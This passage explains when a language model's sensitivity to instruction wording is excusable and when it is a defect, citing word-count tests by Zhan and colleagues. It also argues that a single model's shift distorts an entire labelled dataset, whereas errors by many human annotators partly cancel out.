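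Some sensitivity to wording is therefore excusable because people show it too, but some is not. If two readers could fairly disagree about whether a text is offensive, a model whose rating shifts a little with the instruction is behaving much as people do. In the word-count tests by Zhan and colleagues, however, all five annotators read the instructions the same way and a correct answer was easy to define, so failing under one of those wordings is a defect. Even human-level sensitivity can be a bigger problem in a model than in a person, because one model may label millions of texts under a single instruction. With many human annotators, individual misreadings partly cancel, but a shift in the model's answers affects the whole dataset.
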